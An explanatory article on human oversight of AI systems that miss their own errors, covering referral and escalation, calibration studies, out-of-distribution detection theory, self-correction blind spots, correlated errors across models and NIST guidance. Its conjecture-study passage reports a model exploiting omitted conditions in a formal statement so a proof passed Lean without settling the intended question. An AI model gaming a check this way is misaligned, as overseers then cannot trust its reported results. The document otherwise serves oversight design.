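# Human oversight and escalation when AI systems cannot detect or correct their own errors

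## What an undetected error is, and where people come in

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people to monitor the system and intervene to reduce harm. Hospitals, car makers, trading firms, insurers and benefits offices all depend on some version of it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for uses it classes as high-risk. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), briefly explains why. Under section 3.1, managing AI risks "may need to include human intervention" where the system "cannot detect or correct errors".

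An AI system that finds a fault it cannot fix can at least alert a person to the right case, but if it misses the fault, something else has to bring the person in.

Without such a prompt, people tend to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on student tests. There were two exercises with 41 answers each, so a full check allowed about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

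Automatic alarms shift the problem from noticing faults to noticing when the alarm itself has failed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that nobody can effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Industrial plants therefore need alarms to monitor for faults, which led her to ask "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly".

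### Detected, corrected, missed

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls an error "detected" if a message or signal indicates its presence, and "latent" if none does. It uses "error" for a wrong state inside the system and "failure" for wrong service delivered to the user. Writing on AI usually uses "error" more loosely, to mean the wrong output itself. In that looser sense, an undetected error is a wrong output or action that the system does not flag as wrong or doubtful.

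*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. Suppose a file arrives with its images out of order. The tool detects the error and corrects it by sorting the images, so no person needs to be involved. Next, suppose the images are blurred because the patient moved. The tool can measure the blur but cannot remove it, so it marks the scan as unreadable. The mark shows that a person has to read that scan. Finally, suppose the images are sharp and the patient has a small bleed, but the tool returns a probability of 2%, the same output it would give for a healthy patient.

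The blurred scan and the missed bleed both need a radiologist, but the hospital has to arrange this differently for each. For the blurred scan, it must ensure that the system's signal reaches somebody with the time, skill and authority to act on it. The missed bleed produces no signal, so adding staff to respond to signals would not help, and somebody has to look for errors among outputs that seem fine.

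Industrial safety engineers make this split formally. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of lecture slides on IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, divides dangerous failures into detected and undetected ones. Built-in diagnostic tests find some of them, and the "diagnostic coverage" is the rate of detected dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. To reveal the undetected faults, engineers run a proof test without waiting for a warning. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are fully checking a random sample of unflagged outputs, comparing outputs with what later happened, and reading complaints carefully. The analogy is imperfect because a shutdown valve either closes or does not, while two competent radiologists can disagree about a scan.

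Detectors can also raise false alarms, which Avižienis and colleagues list alongside missed failures as the two ways a detecting mechanism can fail. Making a detector more sensitive to reduce misses usually produces more false alarms. Self-correction can also delay detection. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a plant's failure by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and a 2% score on a bleeding patient is far from an obvious failure.

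### Referral, review, override, escalation

In a *referral*, the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it, as when the software marks the blurred scan and leaves it to a radiologist. Technical papers call this deferral or abstention. In a *review*, a person examines an output, whether or not the system flagged it. If the radiologist changes the result, that is an *override*. An *escalation* passes a case or problem to someone with more authority, expertise or time, as when the radiologist is unsure and takes the scan to a senior colleague.

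Referral starts with the machine, so it can never bring a person an error the machine has not detected. Such an error reaches a person only if someone reviews the output for another reason or if the harm becomes visible. Escalation, which a person usually starts, can also fail. Bainbridge saw that in plants where operators were supposed to call a supervisor when the automatic controls failed, a supervisor who had not practised the task recently could not take over either.

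Whether there is time for any of this depends on whether the system has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can stop or wait without causing harm. A factory press has an obvious one. Rausand notes that some equipment is safe only while something keeps controlling it. Air traffic is a clear example because, as Gaube and colleagues put it, nobody can park or pause an aircraft in flight. Delay can also cause harm in office systems, though the harm is harder to see from the office. A claimant may have rent due while a decision on their benefit claim is on hold.

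### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

The common phrase for human involvement, "human in the loop", covers too many different roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human feedback also trains the model. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the loop with a causal question about what happens if the person does nothing.

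A person is a gate if the AI's output has no effect until they act, like a radiologist who must sign each report before it goes out. If the output takes effect anyway, the person is a switch, like a safety operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and can stop them. The two can look almost the same on a screen. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale of automation on which a computer that acts "if the human approves" sits one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale presents this as one more increment, but a human who doesn't respond blocks the action at the lower level and allows it at the higher one.

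A person who reviews decisions afterwards, from daily logs or in a weekly audit, can usually change only what the system does next. But if an office holds a day's decisions until someone has checked them, that person can still stop each one, and Baum and Laux count this as real-time control with a delay. They also describe people who set limits in advance, for example by adjusting the trigger distance for emergency braking that is too fast for any driver to interrupt.

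People in these positions have very different chances of catching an error the system has not detected. Every wrong output reaches the approver, but mixed in with many correct ones. A watcher sees only what the display shows, and an error that raises no signal looks like normal operation. A later reviewer may have evidence the other two lacked, such as a follow-up scan or a repaid loan, but by then the output has already had its effect.

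Baum and Laux go further and deny that approving is oversight at all. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and placed to monitor the operation and intervene to substantially reduce risk, and a person who clicks "approve" on everything without judgement does not qualify. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes oversight more broadly, as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence the system, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the human in the loop as a common form of it. The broader usage seems more practical. A radiologist who reads each scan properly before signing is doing oversight, though Baum and Laux would say that she holds two roles at once. Their warning applies under either definition, because requiring a person to click "approve" does not ensure that they use judgement.

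They also raise a less familiar worry, that a clinician who works for years with an early-warning system in intensive care may come to judge which patients are in danger the way its model does. She could still override the model, but her judgement would no longer be independent of it, and she may well miss the cases it misses.

### The framework of Gaube and colleagues

The fullest recent attempt to combine these ideas came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, with twenty authors from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight succeeds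 if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to name the people who do it, train them and give them a place in its structure.

They argue for at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks across many outputs and changes the system or the way people use it, as when a developer sees performance drift and retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. Escalation connects the layers, because a person who finds a risk they cannot deal with passes it to someone in another layer.

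The hiring example from Gaube and colleagues shows why one layer of oversight is not enough. An AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio leads to bad transcripts, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager who looks at one low score sees a weak applicant. A technician who compares scores across groups may see the pattern, and a compliance officer can judge whether it amounts to unfair treatment. In writing out the full case, Gaube and colleagues also found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

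In this framework, effective oversight can mean three things, each more demanding than the last. *Handover* means that people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. *Error detection* means that people identify inadequate behaviour themselves and decide whether to override it. *Synergy* means that people step in when outputs are wrong and leave right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone. Handover is enough for the blurred scan. The missed bleed needs at least error detection, which demands more of a radiologist than being available.

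Sterz and others, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, say an individual overseer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over their own conduct (not being exhausted, for example), and the intention to do the job properly. An undetected error can take away the knowledge and leave the other three in place. The radiologist is rested, willing and fully authorised to change the report, but she sees no reason to. Gaube and colleagues accordingly treat monitoring as a search for cues, such as a broken rule of the field, a shift in the usual spread of outputs or a mismatch with an outside benchmark. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly.

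### 100,000 decisions

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong. It refers 10% of cases to people, and those cases contain 1,200 of the errors. Reviewers catch 70% of those errors, or 840.

| | Cases | Wrong outputs | Reviewers correct | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System refers to a person | 10,000 | 1,200 | 840 | 360 |
| System decides alone | 90,000 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
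| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 840 | 1,160 |

Of the 1,160 errors left, the system never referred 800 to a person, and reviewers saw the other 360 and passed them. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors referred to them, but the system refers only 60% of all errors, so the whole process removes 42% of errors (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42).

Each of these figures can go wrong separately, and in practice nobody knows the total number of errors, given here as 2,000. An organisation that counts only its reviewers' corrections will find 840 errors and report an error rate of 0.84%, when the true rate is 2%.

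The number of errors in the referred cases, here 1,200, depends on how well the system's uncertainty matches its mistakes. Perfect reviewers would catch all of these but still leave 800 errors in the other cases. If better referral put 1,600 of the errors in the referred 10%, the same imperfect reviewers would catch 1,120 and leave 880, which is nearly as good as having perfect reviewers and may cost less.

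Setting the figure at 10% is a staffing decision as much as a technical one. At five minutes a case, 10,000 referrals take more than 800 hours. If the office has only half of those hours, the 70% is unlikely to hold.

Reviewers can also introduce errors, which the table leaves out. The referred pile contains 8,800 correct outputs. If reviewers wrongly override 5% of them, they add 440 errors, and the total remaining rises to 1,600. At about 9.5%, they add as many errors as they remove, and the organisation has paid for a review that changes who gets a wrong decision but not how many people do. Gaube and colleagues count limiting these added errors as part of synergy.

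The 800 errors among the 90,000 unreferred cases are harder to find, because only about one unreferred case in 112 is wrong, compared with about one referred case in eight. A random check of 1,000 unreferred cases would find about nine errors, assuming that the checkers recognise them. That would be enough to prove that the problem exists but too few to estimate its size well, since finding nine would be compatible with anything from under 400 to about 1,500 errors among the 90,000. The check would also do nothing for nearly all of the people affected. The 360 people whose errors a reviewer passed may be worse off in one respect, because their files now record that a person looked at the case and agreed.

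## Why AI systems miss their own errors

In the example of 100,000 decisions, the system decided 90,000 cases alone and got 800 of them wrong, and its output did not distinguish those 800 from the rest. This can happen when the system's confidence score is too high or the case is unlike anything in its training data. If the system is a language model (software such as ChatGPT that generates text), it may repeat its mistake when a user asks it to check. A second model may also make the same mistake and agree with the first.

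### Overconfidence

Many AI systems give a score for how likely each output is to be right. The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the outputs are right, so that about 80% of outputs with a score of 80% are right. Developers can calculate a language model's score from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or ask the model for a percentage.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort outputs into bands by score and find, for each band, the gap between the average score and the share of outputs that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs:

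ECE = Σ (outputs in band ÷ all outputs) × |share right in band − average score in band|

A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of 0.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could predict its own success on unsolved mathematics problems. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model assigned a probability to each one and then spent almost three weeks attempting them. The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions and five with faulty statements. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, compared with the roughly 54 implied by its own probabilities.

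| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 |

The gaps average 51.3 points when weighted by the number of problems, so the ECE is 0.513. This test was harsh because the model chose the problems itself, which favours problems where it overestimated its chances, and because predicting success on an open problem is harder than judging a finished answer. Khaitan and colleagues point out that human mathematicians are often bad at such predictions too.

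The gap is smaller on finished answers but still large for some models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. On the proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second-best performer but had an expected calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

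*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. It tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The researchers chose this measure partly because ECE depends on how the confidence bands are chosen. Lower scores are better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing.

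Gemini's tie with the human volunteer is less impressive than it looks because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer only 70.5%, so to reach nearly the same score, the volunteer must have been better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The comparison also includes only one person. Still, a model with a score near 0.1 gives its operators useful information.

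Much of the overconfidence seems to come from the later stages of training. Developers first train a "base" model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and base models are usually fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the training objective, which penalises misplaced probabilities. If scaling the model's higher probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, further training can easily make that improvement. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through "post-training", using example conversations and rewards for good answers. Those rewards usually depend on the answer but not on how much probability the model gave it.

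*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this stage on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Average ECE rose from 0.06 for the base models to 0.22 for the same models in their usual chat format, while accuracy rose by about five points. The researchers also showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as something the user had written. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked.

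Rewarding correct answers during training makes models more overconfident in some settings. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models that were already overconfident grew more confident during reinforcement learning on problems a computer can mark. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident, while those given rewards based on the Brier score were well calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) corrects overconfidence with a round of ordinary supervised training after the reinforcement learning. These results suggest that overconfidence comes largely from training choices, but the experiments used small models, and how well the fixes carry over to the largest ones is an open question.

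Even perfect calibration would leave errors undetected. In the earlier example, 99.1% of the 90,000 unreferred decisions were right, so a system that scored every one of them at 99.1% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help an operator find the 800 wrong ones. To find errors, an operator needs scores that are lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. Even badly calibrated scores can meet this need. In the conjecture study, problems the model solved scored higher than problems it failed about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An operator can rescale such scores using past results, but can do much less with scores that are near 98% for almost every output.

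### Unfamiliar inputs

A system's scores may become unreliable when the cases it receives differ from those it was trained on, a problem called *distribution shift*. For example, a tool trained on adult head scans may start receiving scans of children, or the hospital may buy a new scanner. The tool will still return a probability, which may be high even when the scan is unlike any in its training data.

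One remedy is to add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. However, developers have to build the detector from familiar cases because they cannot collect examples of everything that might turn up. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can be guaranteed to work in general.

In this setting, a classifier trains on examples from a fixed set of classes. It is then given a mixture of cases from those classes and cases from classes it has never seen, in unknown proportions. It must sort the familiar cases correctly and put everything else in one extra class, "unfamiliar". The task is *learnable* if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the best classifier available to it as the training set grows. The same guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for every combination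 of familiar and unfamiliar cases under consideration.

If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, the task of telling them apart is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available classifiers draw the same line between them. This is because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. For example, a grey smudge on a scan may be a small bleed, which the tool learned about, or a rare tumour, which it did not. Whether it is better to flag the smudge depends on how common each condition is among incoming patients, which cannot be estimated from training data without tumours.

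Fang and colleagues then rule out overlap, so that no input could belong to both groups. The task is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, at least one of the available classifiers would flag it as unfamiliar.
- The classifiers have a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that they can divide into two groups in every possible way.
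- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier may accept as familiar.

In machine learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a method can learn from enough examples. That guarantee fails here because any finite training set leaves out cases that may come up later.

For standard fully connected neural networks, the no-overlap version is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition in theory, since each pixel has a limited number of shades, but the guarantee requires extremely flexible classifiers. A related theorem covers families of detectors that rank inputs by familiarity, where any input could rank as the least familiar. For these families, learning fails once the number of possible inputs reaches (28*d* + 14) × log(14*d* + 7), where *d* is the VC dimension. If *d* is one billion, that threshold is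 roughly 650 billion inputs. The number of possible five-pixel greyscale images, at 256 shades per pixel, already exceeds it.

Detection remains possible in narrower settings. If the familiar data come from a finite list of known sources, detection is learnable exactly when one classifier can be nearly the best on both the familiar cases and every kind of unfamiliar case that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues say that this can hold for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in subject and style. A head-scan tool should therefore be able to learn to reject a chest X-ray, but learning to flag a rare disease that resembles a common one is much harder. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers need different detectors for different settings and should not expect a universal one.

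Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the theory is too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. When they stop requiring one guarantee that covers all cases uniformly, several of the negative results become positive. This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the theorems as proof that detectors are useless. It is less useful to a hospital, which does not know in advance which unfamiliar cases it will meet and so cannot easily tell whether it has enough data. The theorems also concern new classes of case. A new scanner changes the images but not the diagnoses, so that kind of shift needs separate testing.

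### Self-checking

Unlike a head-scan tool, a language model can reread its own answer and comment on it. Huang and others (2023) questioned how much this helps. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites their work for the finding that a model's feedback is worse without "oracle labels", which are signals from someone who already has the right answer and can tell the model when it is wrong. In live use, there is usually no one to provide these signals.

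A model might fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To distinguish these causes, Tsui planted the same error either at the end of the model's own reply, which the model could then continue, or in the user's message. The test had 286 trivial tasks (such as a reply giving 1 + 1 as 3), 1,313 school maths problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 problems with actual mistakes made by language models.

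Tsui defines a model's "blind spot" as the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without a separate reasoning phase. At that average, a model that recovered from 60 out of 100 errors in a user's message would recover from only about 21 of the same errors in its own. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models on which the test could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

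These errors were planted, and Tsui warns against reading 64.5% as a rate for live use. The result for natural errors is in some ways more worrying. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and not corrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. That is a lower bound on the share they could have caught in the first place, but it also means they missed around nine in ten on a second look. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize many of those.

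The planted-error blind spot seems to come from the training data. Example conversations rarely show anyone making a mistake and then fixing it. In five common collections, the median number of words that mark a change of course, such as "Wait" or "However", was zero. In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. When Tsui trained one small model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Just adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% across the non-reasoning models.

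Tsui measured that last number by adding "Wait" only to wrong answers. An operator who does not know which answers are wrong has to add it to all of them, and under pressure some models give up correct answers as well as fixing wrong ones. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested how models respond when someone challenges their answers, and found Gemini 3 Pro stable but Claude Sonnet 4.5 extremely susceptible to explicit contradiction.

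Outside feedback avoids this problem because it does not depend on the model's opinion of its own work. In the conjecture study, solutions counted only if they passed Lean, a program that checks that each step of a formal proof follows. But a proof can pass Lean without settling what the mathematicians meant to ask. This happened with two further problems, where the written question left out conditions and the model exploited the gap. In one of them, setting a number to zero left an equation that imposed no real condition.

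Khaitan and colleagues also had one model translate each formal statement back into plain English and another compare the result with the source. On an earlier draft, this check caught two real faults, an omitted condition and a dropped part of a theorem. It passed all thirteen final versions, apparently including both problems with missing conditions. The comparison was limited by the quality of the statement it started from.

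Developers can also use this kind of feedback during training. Tsui attributes much of the backtracking in reasoning models to reinforcement learning with known right answers. In the calibration results, however, similar training raised confidence faster than accuracy. Such training may therefore make a model better at fixing mistakes while it works but worse at signalling doubt about the mistakes that remain.

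### Why models guess

A language model could avoid many errors by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the field has trained models not to. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Under that scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

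One proposal is to include a confidence threshold *t* in each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

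The reward experiments on small models fit this account, since they show that rewarding correctness alone produces overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that training optimises what developers measure, which generally doesn't include calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They acknowledge that retrieving documents, using tools and comparing repeated answers are effective, but say that the problem persists even in the newest models.

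Some tests now penalise wrong answers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) runs AA-Omniscience, which adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index score of 43, one point below GPT-6 Astra's. If the scoring has not changed, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%, so when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly three-quarters of the time.

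OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, rightly stresses that confident falsehoods are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. But abstaining leaves questions unanswered. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly. It answers 1% of these questions wrongly and declines the other 99%. A model of that size probably gets few questions right, so an office that used it would have many referrals, though almost no undetected errors.

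### Asking a second model

If a model cannot catch its own error, another model might. This works well when the two make unrelated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' mistakes are unrelated, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

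When two models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, and the effect of accuracy remained after the researchers allowed for company, size and design. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known link gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, where the models were both right, but that seems unlikely to explain most of it.

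Suppose two models each answer 10,000 questions with four options, and each gets 1,000 wrong. A person reviews every question on which they disagree, and the office accepts every answer on which they agree. If the errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 100 of the first model's 1,000 errors and picks the same wrong option on about 33 of them, so the office accepts about 33 wrong answers. If the second model is instead wrong on half of the first model's errors, and the two pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on HELM, the office accepts 300 wrong answers.

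| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 100 | 500 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 33 | 300 |
| Cases that go to a person | 1,867 | 1,200 |
| First model's errors among those cases | 967 | 700 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 0.4% | 3.4% |

When the models' errors are correlated, the person has fewer cases to review, so the arrangement seems to run more smoothly. But the accepted answers are wrong more than eight times as often as when the errors are independent. An office that assumed independence could not detect this from the number of disagreements unless it also knew how often each model was wrong.

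Adding more models does not necessarily help catch errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer that a model had given.

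The same problem arises when models grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company.

Even in the correlated case above, a second model still exposes 700 of the 1,000 errors. Tsui's results suggest that a second copy of the same model could also help, because it receives the first copy's answer as someone else's work. That should correct errors that the model has the knowledge to fix. For the rest, an operator needs a checker that fails on different questions, which is harder to find among the most accurate models because they tend to fail together.

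### What current systems catch

Current systems catch their own errors best when they can test an answer, such as when a program crashes, a column of figures doesn't add up, or a proof skips a step. Longer reasoning also removes some simple mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, goes through the word letter by letter and reliably answers 1.

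Asking a model the same question several times can expose an invented fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looks normal on its own, but the differences between them show that the model was guessing. The method fails for a falsehood that the model learned from its training text, because the model may well give the same reply every time.

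Other models may have learned the same error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On some of these, every model chose the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

The small bleed that the head-scan tool scored at 2% is an error that almost any method would struggle to catch. The image is sharp and resembles the thousands of healthy scans in the training data, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to flag it. Running the tool again would normally give the same 2%. A second tool might help, but if its developers trained it on similar scans, it could easily miss the same bleed. There is also no test or rule to check the output against, and the first sign of the error may be the patient getting worse.

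## What NIST, ISO and US federal guidance ask for

The head-scan tool gives no sign that it has missed a bleed, so the hospital needs its own safeguards. In the United States, the best-known guidance on this is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 72 outcomes for organisations to aim for, under four headings: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the system's purpose and setting), Measure (testing and monitoring) and Manage (responding to risks). An online Playbook suggests actions for each outcome.

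### From known limits to shutdown

The NIST outcomes that matter for undetected errors build on one another, although NIST does not prescribe an order. Under Map 2.2, an organisation documents the system's "knowledge limits" and how people may use and oversee its output. A hospital might record that its AI tool was trained only on scans of adults, that it often misses very small bleeds, and that a radiologist reads every scan whatever its score. Under Map 3.5, the hospital also defines, assesses and documents its process for human oversight. Govern 3.2 adds policies that define people's roles in working with the system and overseeing it. Clear roles could prevent the problem that Gaube and colleagues described, where two overseers each leave the job to the other.

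The hospital can only document limits that somebody knows about. Measure 2.6 therefore asks for evidence that the system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits", and for safety metrics that cover response times. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on testing, suggests stress-testing a system beyond its known limits, recreating the conditions of past incidents and near misses, and rehearsing incident plans and timing the response. The hospital could give the tool scans of children, check whether it rejects them, and measure how long each rejected scan waits for a radiologist. These tests would not help with the missed bleed, which was on an ordinary-looking scan.

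Measure 2.4 covers monitoring in live use. NIST suggests setting alerts for when new inputs or outputs differ from those in testing, and having trained people with clear responsibilities review unexpected data. Suppose the tool normally gives 8% of scans a high probability of bleeding, and one month the figure drops to 4%. An alert could lead someone to discover that a new scanner makes bleeds harder to detect. But a single missed bleed would barely change the figure.

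The suggestion most likely to expose that bleed is to check outputs against the truth as it becomes known. If a second scan two days later shows the bleed, somebody can compare that result with the original score of 2%. The patient has gone two days without treatment, but the hospital now knows about an error that the tool never flagged. NIST gives this suggestion no more prominence than the other six under Measure 2.4.

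The same chapter lists possible responses to an alert. An organisation can notify other people before the system acts, request human review after it acts, or warn users that the system is outside the conditions in which it was validated. It can also trace where an error has spread.

Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that does not work as intended. This means bypassing or switching off all or part of the system. NIST covers corrections to individual outputs in Manage 4.1, which includes "appeal and override" in the plan for monitoring a system after deployment, along with incident response and recovery. Measure 3.3 adds a way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes.

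NIST's *Manage*, another Playbook chapter, is more specific about the shutdown duty. It recommends backup systems, incident thresholds that trigger a bypass or shutdown, root-cause analysis, and criteria for returning the system to use. It also recommends that organisations share errors and near misses with others that have similar systems.

A threshold works only if somebody counts the errors. The hospital might decide to switch the tool off after five confirmed misses in a month. If nobody compares old scores with later scans, the hospital will confirm no misses and the tool will stay on.

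### How much the framework requires

NIST says only that undetected errors may need human intervention, and it leaves the choice of metrics and their threshold values to human judgement. It also says that its actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may choose among the categories. None of the 72 outcomes sets an error rate, a staffing level or a *catch rate* (the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they correct). The outcomes often don't specify who does the work, as when oversight processes "are defined, assessed, and documented".

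Two offices like the one in the earlier example could each have 2,000 errors, with 1,200 of them in the cases that go to reviewers. If the reviewers in one office catch 70% of the errors they see, 1,160 remain, as in the earlier example. If those in the other catch 20%, 1,760 remain. Both offices can have a written process, trained overseers and a working off switch. They would have to test their reviewers to discover the difference, for instance by planting known errors among the cases. Measure 1.2 arguably calls for this, since it recommends regularly assessing the effectiveness of existing controls, and human review is a control. But it does not mention reviewers, and an office could easily decide that a record of who attended training was enough.

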